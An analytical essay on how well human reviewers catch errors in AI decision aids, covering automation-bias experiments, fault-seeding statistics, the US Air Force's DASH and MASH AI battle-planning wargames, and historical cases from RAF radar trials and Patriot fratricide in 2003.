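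The same thing could happen to the duty officer. If the tool always ranks one unit's requests low and the officer follows the ranking, the officer will rarely find out what those flights would have achieved. Reviewing proposals one at a time may never expose this error. Evaluators can test for it by seeding a consistent bias over a whole shift, and an organisation can guard against it by checking a random sample of the requests the tool ranked low.

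The task was artificial because physicians had only the label and the outcome to go on, while in practice a doctor would also know the patient's history. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and think the physicians might have weighed the evidence more seriously if the system had been described as experimental. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how they treated the patients, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified the people who most needed watching.

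### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Two recent military experiments found less deference to AI, though neither establishes how well officers would catch its errors. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of an AI system used for choosing military targets. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

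Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

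The result is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But it measures willingness to approve, so it has the same weakness as the approval rates of officers A and B. Soldiers who distrust AI may reject more of its good targets as well as more of its bad ones, which changes their threshold but not their d′. The extra information made soldiers more willing to approve AI-recommended strikes, which is an improvement only if the additional strikes were justified. A follow-up with seeded faults, such as a target whose supporting data contradict the recommendation, could show whether soldiers got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or only changed how readily they approve them.

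Kahn and colleagues included wrong advice in their experiment. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft in ten pictures as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

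On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Many of those trials involved correct advice, so these figures understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that rate at 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in practice rounds.

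Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told it was still being tested (4.6 per cent), whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Testing made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers. If officers behave like the cadets, what a headquarters tells them about a tool's test record will affect how carefully they check the tool, so the headquarters should avoid overselling it.

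Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates the participants' distrust. The study counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, and its totals are about what one would expect if they included trials in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

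Military training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but so may other differences between the groups. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. Cadets looking at aircraft in a survey are also quite different from experienced officers on a night shift.

### Why rare faults slip through

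Airports have long dealt with a version of this problem. Bombs in hand luggage are so rare that an X-ray screener may never see one, so airports can't judge from real cases whether the screener would spot it. Many therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fake and records whether they caught it.

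The fake images also keep screeners in the habit of finding things. In a laboratory study published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers doing a search task modelled on baggage screening missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Signal detection theory can explain why reviewers miss rare faults without assuming they are careless. If faults are rare, a slightly suspicious proposal is probably sound, so a sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence before rejecting it. The table shows the expected results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who always sets the rejection threshold to minimize total errors.

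| Share of proposals that are faulty | Faults caught | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 3 | 74% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

In every row, the reviewer is equally good at telling faults from sound proposals. Real people, like Wolfe's volunteers, adjust their thresholds in the same direction as this reviewer, but much less. Attention also fades during long, uneventful monitoring, which makes people slower to take over when something goes wrong.

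The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary rejection, the best threshold at one fault in 100 is the same as at one in two with both errors weighted equally, and the reviewer should again catch 84 per cent of faults. Organisations can encourage this by making rejections easy, for example by giving officers a quick way to request a second look and never penalising them for using it.

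A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the table, when a tool improves from faults in one in ten proposals to one in 100, the share of proposals with faults that get past the reviewer falls from 5.4 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But the reviewer now catches only a tenth of the faults instead of nearly half, so the safety comes almost entirely from the tool, and an organisation would be wrong to keep citing human review as its main protection.

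Most experiments include far more errors than reviewers would meet in service. In an Imperial College experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, researchers planted serious errors in three of six cases. Such experiments are good for comparing two screens or two training courses, but their catch rates are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday use.

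An organisation can get a more realistic figure by seeding faults sparsely over many shifts, or it can keep seeding after the system goes live, as the airports do. Permanent seeding changes the work it measures, so the catch rate holds only while the seeding continues. Seeded faults also take up review time, which matters if reviewers are already near their workload limit. They have to look like real errors, or reviewers may become expert at spotting the seeded ones.

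### How many faults are enough

Suppose officers catch all 60 faults that evaluators plant. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a run of good luck is always possible. If the true miss rate is p and the faults are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators can find the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5 per cent of the time:

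(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.9 per cent

If officers catch about 60 faults in a row, evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence that officers miss no more than about 5 per cent of such faults. When officers miss none, dividing three by the number of faults gives the approximate limit. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, officers would have to catch 299 in a row. If they miss one, evaluators need 473 faults to reach the same limit.

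The headquarters in the helicopter example made the weaker claim that its officers reject at least 90 per cent of bad proposals. Catching all of 29 faults, or all but one of 46, would support this claim at the same level of confidence.

At 20 proposals an hour, collecting 300 faults takes 75 hours if one in five proposals contains a fault, and 750 hours if one in fifty does. Few exercises last that long, which is another reason to continue seeding faults once the system is in use.

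The arithmetic also assumes that results are independent, which is not true when the same people review several faults. Suppose 12 officers review five faults each, and results from the same officer have a correlation of 0.2. A standard rough correction treats the 60 faults as about 33 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 5 to about 9 per cent. Adding officers therefore helps more than giving the same officers more faults.

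Evaluators also cannot pool different kinds of faults to reach a large sample. Three hundred trials with a closed landing site would show almost nothing about whether officers notice a dropped request, so each important hazard needs its own set of trials. If there are too many hazards for that many trials, the headquarters can reserve the largest samples for faults that would kill someone and accept a wider margin of error for the rest.

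## The US Air Force experiments with AI-generated battle plans

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the US Air Force ran at least five experiments in which AI tools did part of the planning for simulated combat. In the published results, the tools were much faster than people, and in one experiment the best tool also made far fewer mistakes. The Air Force has published almost nothing about how well people caught the tools' mistakes.

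Four of the events belong to a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The other, MASH, combined several DASH tools. The main participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the method. Battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home bases, while software developers watch. The developers then have two weeks to write a tool that helps with one decision. They test it in further simulated runs and revise it in response to the battle managers' comments. The Air Force takes the decisions from its "Transformational Model", which divides command and control into 52 decisions.

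| Event | Decision | Developers | Operators | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable? | Four companies, one military team | US and Canadian | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July–August 2025 | Which weapon system suits the target best? | Six companies, one military team | US | Recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options |
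| DASH 3, September 2025 | What is the whole course of action? | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian and British | Best tool: under a minute, 97% viable. People: about 19 minutes, 48% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force and Space Force | No overall figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Which actions to take, and the course of action | Companies and military teams | US Air Force and Space Force | No figures |

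### Faster recommendations and many more of them

The first experiment concerned what the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity", in which a battle manager decides how to respond to an enemy unit or a friendly one in trouble, for example by ordering an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. Henley (2025) reports in an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that battle managers worked through one scenario without AI and then similar ones with it. With the tools, average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been without them. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

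Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the series, said that machine errors were "on par with human error". If he meant that the error rate stayed the same, the number of errors tripled along with the number of solutions. For example, people who previously reviewed ten solutions, including two bad ones, would now review 30, including six bad ones.

DASH 2 produced far more options. The tools had to match weapons to targets, which can mean finding two armed aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link to connect them all. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem and two minutes per solution, a single reviewer would need about 200 hours to check one tool's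 output.

The tools rank their solutions, and battle managers look at the top of the list. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the ranking, but the Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked solution was sound. It did disclose that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If the invalid recommendations were scattered at random through the list, a battle manager who looked at the top three would find at least one of them about 66 per cent of the time before the correction and 27 per cent after it. The ranking would lower these figures only if it could detect errors that the algorithm missed when making the recommendations.

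Officers have given different figures for the speed-up. Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the series from Cannon, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the AI about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI was 120 times faster to finish its batch, or 400 times faster per plan. These figures may all be right, since they may describe different tools or stages of the work.

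For oversight, the useful measure is how long it takes a person to approve a plan they have good reason to believe in. If a careful check takes two minutes per plan, checking the AI's ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three of their own. People also do some of the checking as they write, whereas the eight seconds the AI took include no human checking.

Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. An error like this is easy to miss because the weapon is real, available and suited to the target on a clear day. Claude expected that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans would work.

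Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks and balances, and said that a system for real use would take longer to write. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, commander of the 805th Combat Training Squadron, which hosts the series, attributed some of the errors in these early events to missing information. He told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. A person would have considered the weather without being prompted. Organisations that write such scenarios may therefore make a tool look careless by leaving something out, or make it look competent by leaving out whatever it handles badly.

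The Department of War's official account of DASH 2, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software as being as accurate as people. That is compatible with what Claude said if people also made many mistakes, as they did in the next experiment.

### How much the 97 per cent figure shows

In DASH 3, the tools had to produce complete courses of action. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, intelligence and suppression of air defences. Other problems were less familiar to air battle managers, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

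*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, another official release, by Henley, reports the main results. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard. The release also describes the machine recommendations as "up to 90%" faster, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since cutting 19 minutes to under one is a reduction of about 95 per cent.

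The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Picking the winner after the event also inflates its score. If all seven teams' tools really produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 90 per cent through luck alone. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 48 to 97 per cent, so at least one tool probably did write better plans than most of the participants in this setting. A headquarters that bought one of the other tools might get one that performs more like the 70 per cent tool from DASH 2.

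The conditions were difficult for the human participants, as Ohlund acknowledged in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put operators in unfamiliar situations and gave them an hour to solve problems that involved several armed services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the event was unclassified, participants worked with approximations of the networks and weapons data they knew.

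Breaking Defense points out that the tools, like the human crews, were new to the task. According to Ohlund, people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered what they had read, and the best tools did not. This advantage would carry over to any crisis in which staff have to absorb new information quickly. But the developers of the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form that their software could use, and the "under a minute" figure excludes that work. A fairer comparison would include the preparation time or give the human crews a searchable version of the same cleaned-up data.

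Kass's four requirements for a valid experiment, described earlier, help show which of these problems matter most. DASH does well on the first, that people must be able to use the new capability. The tools worked, they needed little training, and their developers were in the room. Real users would not have the developers there, so some of this success may disappear later.

The experiment also does fairly well at detecting a change, at least in speed, because a fall from 19 minutes to one is obvious without statistics. The viability figures are less certain because the Air Force has not published how many plans the judges scored. If the 48 per cent came from 12 viable plans out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 67 per cent.

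Some of the improvement in DASH 1 probably came from practice, which makes the software's effect harder to isolate. The battle managers did the unaided run first, and by the assisted runs they had practised similar scenarios alongside the people writing the software. The organisers cannot reverse the order, because the tools do not exist on the first day, but they could add a second unaided run on the last day to measure how much faster people had become at working unaided. It would also help to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from machines.

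The series is weakest on the last requirement, that results apply to real operations, and weather is the clearest example. Some plans in DASH 2 had been unsuitable for cloudy conditions. The DASH 3 simulation still could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay, a method called "white carding". A tool can respond correctly to a closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud, so the 97 per cent figure does not establish that developers had fixed the error Claude described. Ohlund replied that weather was not a primary focus and that the Air Force intends to include it in future.

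The squadron runs a parallel series of "capstone" events for software that is closer to use. The November 2025 event did include weather, closed air bases and shortages of aircraft and weapons. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that replanning was faster with Palantir's tools, but gives no error rates.

Confusion is even harder to simulate than weather. Losey reports that the Air Force's Eliahu Niewood said the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames, and suggested that AI versions of commanders and operators might help. Until wargames can simulate this confusion, a tool that works from one agreed set of facts avoids much of the difficulty of wartime planning, when reports are late and contradict each other.

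Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, said that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his staff "go in expecting to unlock new things". The 97 per cent figure comes from an early experiment and should not be treated as a pass mark.

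### What the experiments measured about oversight

Officials have consistently said people will keep the final decision. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, an Air Force official said the goal is to deliver capabilities that give "our warfighters" a decision advantage. The article describes the intended product as an AI staff officer that drafts plans and gives no orders. Claude went further and presented human review as the remedy for bad plans, so the experiments should show whether that review works.

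In an interview published by Osborn (2026), Ohlund said the 2025 series was meant to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had tools that were ready or nearly so, and how good the AI was. These aims did not include testing whether battle managers could tell a good machine-generated plan from a bad one, and the experiments were not set up to do so.

The Air Force may have relevant data anyway. During DASH 2, specialists from its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance, workload and "teaming dynamics". The Department of War said the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while "keeping humans at the center of the process". It did not report how many bad recommendations people rejected, how long they spent on each recommendation or how often they changed a plan before accepting it.

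The DASH 3 result makes these missing numbers more important. In that setting people wrote viable plans less than half the time, and people with the same training would have to review the machine's plans. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, and someone who could not plan a complicated strike may still notice that it relies on a closed airfield. But reviewers cannot catch errors that they lack the knowledge to recognize. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. He valued the tool because it might suggest options he would not have thought of, but he would also find those options the hardest to check.

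The protection that human review provides depends partly on how often the tool's plans are viable. If 97 per cent of the plans were viable, and a reviewer rejected half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones, the share of bad plans would fall from 3 per cent before review to 1.7 per cent of those approved. If only 70 per cent were viable, bad plans would still make up 19 per cent of those the same reviewer approved. Human review of this quality would be a small extra protection in the first case and inadequate in the second. The Air Force has not published anything that shows which figures would be realistic for its battle managers.

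The Air Force could test whether battle managers catch flawed machine plans with little extra work, because judges have already sorted such plans into viable and non-viable ones. It could mix the non-viable plans, which contain realistic errors, with sound ones and record which plans battle managers reject and how long they take. The use of an infrared weapon in cloudy weather would be a good error to start with.

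The published evidence on trust is mainly what participants said afterwards. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she had been sceptical, but that her trust grew as she worked with the tools. She called some of their plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. This is encouraging because it suggests that she was still looking for the missing 20 per cent, but it is one person's account in an official release. The Air Force has not published any measurements of trust before and after the event, and these would be useful only alongside each tool's error rate. It would be a bad sign if trust grew equally in the 97 per cent tool and the 70 per cent tool. Too little trust is also a problem. The War Zone describes a test several years ago in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him.

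Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. The release defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant AI output, which would seem to include the 3 per cent of the best tool's plans that were not viable, as well as the bad plans from other tools. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as an invented aircraft or a missile with a made-up range. The organisers tied the tools to a fixed set of checked data, which is a well-known way to reduce errors of that kind.

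But a count of hallucinations in the narrow sense would leave out the infrared weapon error, because the tool failed to consider something rather than inventing it. The report also depends on how many outputs the organisers examined and how closely. Henley writes that they monitored the outputs diligently but doesn't say how many they checked. With thousands of machine-generated options in an hour, as in DASH 2, they could have checked only a sample.

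### Three tools in a chain

The May 2026 experiment, MASH, was a bigger step for oversight than its modest publicity suggests, because it linked three decisions that DASH had studied separately. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the last added any support the plan needed. In each simulation, the three tools came from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). An "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

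Few results are available so far. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing but that early trends again showed considerably faster decisions. The only concrete comparison comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time, though by then they had also had a week's practice. At that rate, each tasking gets ten or twelve minutes of the team's time. That could be plenty if people only have to check the tools' calculations, but nobody has published how the team used those minutes.

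Chaining tools together changes what a reviewer has to check. If each of three tools gets 90 per cent of its outputs right, their errors are independent and no tool corrects an earlier one, 73 per cent of the finished plans are free of errors. If each tool gets 97 per cent right, the figure is 91 per cent. A later tool might expose an earlier mistake, for example when no weapon can achieve the recommended effect, or it might build on the mistake.

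In a hypothetical case, the first tool wrongly classifies a drifting ship that needs help as hostile and recommends an attack. The second correctly finds the best weapon for a ship of that size, and the third correctly adds tankers, an escort and a safe route. The battle manager receives a detailed plan in which the fuel, timing and route are all right, so even a careful check of those details won't reveal the error. To catch it, the reviewer has to think to check the first tool's classification and what it was based on.

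Handovers between tools can also go wrong. If one company's software uses "available" for any aircraft on the base and another's takes it to mean fuelled and armed, both tools can work as designed and still produce an impossible plan. The orchestrator is meant to prevent such mismatches, and Ohlund said that MASH showed it could exchange data between companies' products seamlessly. That is impressive engineering after two weeks, but the published accounts do not describe any attempt to feed the orchestrator bad or conflicting data and see who noticed.

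The Air Force wants to be able to replace any tool with a better one. Henley explains in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission* that, to make this easy, the laboratory gave battle managers a single screen that looked the same whichever company's software was running behind it. This saves retraining and reduces the risk of pressing the wrong button, but it may also hide which tool is running, and so which errors a reviewer should look for. A battle manager who has learned that one tool tends to ignore cloud will keep watching for that error after a switch to a tool that handles cloud well but overestimates fuel. If all seven teams had supplied a tool for every decision, there would have been 210 possible chains with a different team at each step, far too many to test one by one with human crews.

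Labelling each step with the tool and version that produced it and letting reviewers open the intermediate results would help. Evaluators could then plant the same kind of fault at the first, second or third step and compare how often people catch it. An early fault is probably the hardest to catch, because each later step makes the plan look more complete.

MASH also raised the question of who has the authority to decide. Ohlund noted that an Air Force battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation, but can prepare the options for a general who can. He wants computers to consider every possibility so that the right commander gets the "highest quality menu of decisions". The battle manager would then pass on parts of a plan outside their field, and the general would choose from a list that three tools had already narrowed down twice or more. The battle manager and the general could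 each reasonably assume that the other had checked the plan. Including Space Force personnel in the MASH crews is a sensible partial solution, since they could judge the space elements of a plan.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who then ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, had urged more caution in September 2025. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he recommended starting with narrow uses, where people have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. The single decisions in DASH fit this advice better than a chain of decisions does. Breaking a long chain into steps that people can inspect would preserve some of the benefit, if they have time to inspect them.

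In MASH, battle managers examined the tools critically. The organisers had asked them, as expert evaluators, to look for flaws in the software's reasoning and report them to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but it does not measure oversight, because people assigned to find flaws for two weeks will find more of them than people trying to get through an hour's taskings.

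### The July 2026 experiment

The next DASH, in July 2026, added two features that would suit a test of oversight. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Software from the research laboratory also measured each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers.

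A change in the rules makes an excellent inject because a plan that was lawful when the tool wrote it may be forbidden by the time a battle manager approves it. The logs would record whether the tool withdrew the plan, whether the battle manager noticed the problem, and how long either took. The release does not report what happened. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the event, said it demonstrated that a well-designed human-machine team can free up operators' mental capacity, but the release gives no figures for this. It is also unknown whether operators used that capacity to check plans or to handle more of them.

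Ohlund said that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This will make it harder for judges to score plans as viable or not, and for reviewers to say that a machine's plan is wrong. The Air Force may need to have several experts rate each plan independently and report how much they disagree.

The Air Force also intends to move tools that succeed in these experiments onto classified networks, where crews would use them in a war. Battle managers would have familiar systems and weapons data there. If the Air Force repeated the September 2025 comparison on those networks, with experienced crews and real weather, it would learn how much the unfamiliar setting contributed to the battle managers' 48 per cent result.

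## Exercises with whole headquarters and the changes to roles they produce

The Air Force's DASH crews solved problems in runs of about an hour, whereas a headquarters works around the clock. Its staff depend on the previous shift, the levels of command above and below them, and the people who manage passwords. Some failures of oversight appear only when all these people work together.

Suppose the duty officer in the helicopter example discovers at 02:00 that the tool is using old weather data. The officer checks every forecast by phone until 06:00, then goes home. If the officer forgets to mention the problem, the next officer will trust the tool. On a busy night, an officer who has 20 open matters and remembers to hand over each one 95 per cent of the time has only about a 36 per cent chance of passing on all 20.

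A deputy may be authorized to reject a flight but have an account that only allows viewing it. When a data link fails, the headquarters and the helicopter base may continue working from different lists. The written procedure may still require staff to agree the plan at 18:00, although the tool now revises it every few minutes, so nobody is sure which version the commander approved.

A multi-day exercise can expose such problems, and the fix may be to change someone's job rather than the software. Before it had a working radar chain, the Royal Air Force worked out many of the new jobs that radar would require.

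### The Biggin Hill trials, 1936–37

In the summer of 1936, Britain's first operational radar station was still under construction. DeGering reports in *Radar Contact* that half the "hostile" bombers on daylight raids had escaped interception in the RAF's 1934 exercises. Radar would show roughly where the bombers were, but someone would still have to turn that position into an order a fighter pilot could follow. Henry Tizard, who chaired the Air Ministry's scientific committee on air defence, asked for trials to find out how to do this and how long it would take.

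According to Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, the trials began on 5 August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. A few RAF officers and a civilian scientist, B. G. Dickins, worked in the operations room. They had no radar, so at first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height. This gave the controllers the kind of information that radar might one day supply, so they could practise using it.

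Tizard proposed a simple rule for directing the fighters:

1. Mark the fighters and the bombers on the map and draw a line between them.
2. Measure the angle between this line and the bombers' course.
3. Send the fighters off at the same angle from their own end of the line, so that the two courses converge.
4. When a new position arrives, do it again.

The line and the two courses form an isosceles triangle, so both groups fly the same distance to the meeting point. If they start 30 miles apart and the angle is 40 degrees, each flies 15 ÷ cos 40°, or just under 20 miles. At 180 miles an hour, this takes about six and a half minutes. The controller doesn't need to know the bombers' speed as long as the fighters are at least as fast, because faster fighters arrive early.

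The rule fails when the bombers turn, since the controller then needs a new angle and is working from an old position. At 180 miles an hour, a report that is one minute old is already three miles out. The organisers therefore made the bombers' behaviour harder to predict in stages:

| Stage | What the bombers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First series | Flew a known, straight course at an agreed height | Fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs |
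| Second series | Changed course at will | Frequent redirection, delays and some failures |
| By April 1937 | Changed course, height and speed | Fighters came within three miles in 85% of 20 trials |

The last figure measures something easier than the first, although it is almost as high. A pilot three miles from a bomber might see it on a clear day but would probably miss it in cloud. The samples are also small. Seventeen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent. The results still showed that directing fighters from the ground was feasible, which was what the RAF most needed to know before reorganising its air defences around radar.

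The trials also changed the RAF's idea of who should direct the fighters. Someone suggested early on that the two navigation officers should have equipment to calculate courses automatically, but the RAF officers initially decided that a practised eye or dead reckoning (estimating positions from speed, course and time) worked best. During one run, the station commander, Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, noticed that someone had worked out the wrong heading. There was no time to recalculate, so he judged a correction by eye, and the fighter met the bomber. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work without formal calculation. Over the next year, the team found that the best controllers could manage up to four interceptions at once.

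This gave the RAF a new role with a measured workload limit. The pilots' role changed too, because they now had to follow directions from someone on the ground who could not see what they saw. According to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*, Tizard had to overcome strong resistance from some senior military figures to hold the trials. In the wartime system, the controller gave the flight leader a course and height until the leader saw the enemy and called "Tally ho!" The leader then directed the attack, and everyone on the radio knew from the call that the leader was now in charge.

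### What Biggin Hill left out

The trials did too little to test how an enemy would respond to radar. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the radar research, had predicted in February 1936 that successful detection in fair weather would drive bombers to attack at night or through cloud. At a meeting in April 1937, there was still reluctance to try night interceptions, although Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, suggested a limited number. When German bombers turned to night raids in 1940, the radar that night fighters needed was not yet ready. Campbell criticizes Dowding on this point, but she is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who arranged the trials and later replaced Dowding.

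Radio interference received more attention. German and French broadcasting stations disrupted every exercise, and officers proposed asking the Post Office or the Admiralty to jam the radios.

The trials also raised a dispute over who controlled them. Before they began, Dowding complained that the station commander and Tizard would control everything. In December 1937 he learned of the next programme by chance and demanded that all future instructions go through his headquarters. The Air Ministry replied that the station commander had written the programme himself, under arrangements Dowding had agreed to. An RAF history that Campbell quotes describes this freedom from "undue guidance from higher authority" as an important strength, because the people who would do the work in wartime solved the practical problems. But it also meant that Dowding, who would depend on the results, did not always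 know what the experimenters were testing.

### The filter room

At Biggin Hill, the RAF worked out how to use a bomber's position, but the radar chain would produce many conflicting positions. Two stations might report one formation in two places, or two formations close together might look like one. Staff had to sort out these reports before a controller could act on them. The RAF called this filtering, and staff developed it mainly at Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, and in the air exercises of 1937 to 1939.

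The first experimental filter room took reports from three radar stations in August 1937. A review of that exercise calculated that a sector, the local area from which a controller directed fighters, needed one position a minute for each raid. It also calculated that the person reading positions to a group headquarters might have to pass on reports from five stations. If each station reported six times a minute, that person would have to read out a position every two seconds.

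The full system divided the work among several people:

| Role | Task | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar observer | Report the position of each echo | Scientists, then RAF technical staff and clerks |
| Plotter | Mark each report on the filter room map | Clerks |
| Filterer | Decide which reports belong to the same raid | Senior non-commissioned officers from any trade; specially selected officers from June 1940 |
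| Teller | Read the filtered tracks to the operations rooms | Filter room staff |
| Sector controller | Direct the fighters towards the raid | Mostly pilots |

The Royal Air Force's official history of operational research describes how scientists studied these jobs as well as the equipment. E. C. Williams's team flew test aircraft past the stations, filtered the reports and compared the resulting tracks to find each station's errors. They also found that RAF staff who had worked at the radar two or three hours a day for six months were better observers than the scientists. Other scientists sat in operations rooms during exercises and watched how controllers used the information. The 1939 summer exercise was the filter room's first major test under RAF control.

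The RAF still had the wrong people working as filterers. Willbond explains in *Brief History of the Genesis and Evolution of the Fighter Control Branch* that the filter room's output was getting worse with experience. An analysis identified the filterer's job as the key. The filterer decided what every commander further down the chain would believe was in the sky, although the job looked like clerical work. In February 1940 the RAF approved recruiting officers for the role, usually with degrees in science or mathematics. It appointed the first 15 on 10 June, a month before the Battle of Britain began.

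An organisation that introduces AI should look for similar jobs. A clerk who merges duplicate requests before the helicopter tool ranks them may influence the flights more than the officer who approves the list. A short trial with a few hand-picked people would probably miss this, as the early radar trials did when enthusiastic scientists ran the filter room.

The scientists stayed after the war began, and from October 1939 they analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid, so the RAF kept learning from real operations. The Biggin Hill trials had given the RAF years to learn how to use its radar, fighters and pilots together. The official history credits Biggin Hill with developing "the technique that won the Battle of Britain", which is too generous to any one set of trials, since the RAF also needed the radar, the fighters and the pilots themselves.

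### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system was finished, but its crews' role was poorly defined. Patriot tracks objects with radar, classifies them as aircraft or different kinds of missile, and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Army Research Laboratory counted these two among 11 US Patriot engagements, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft.

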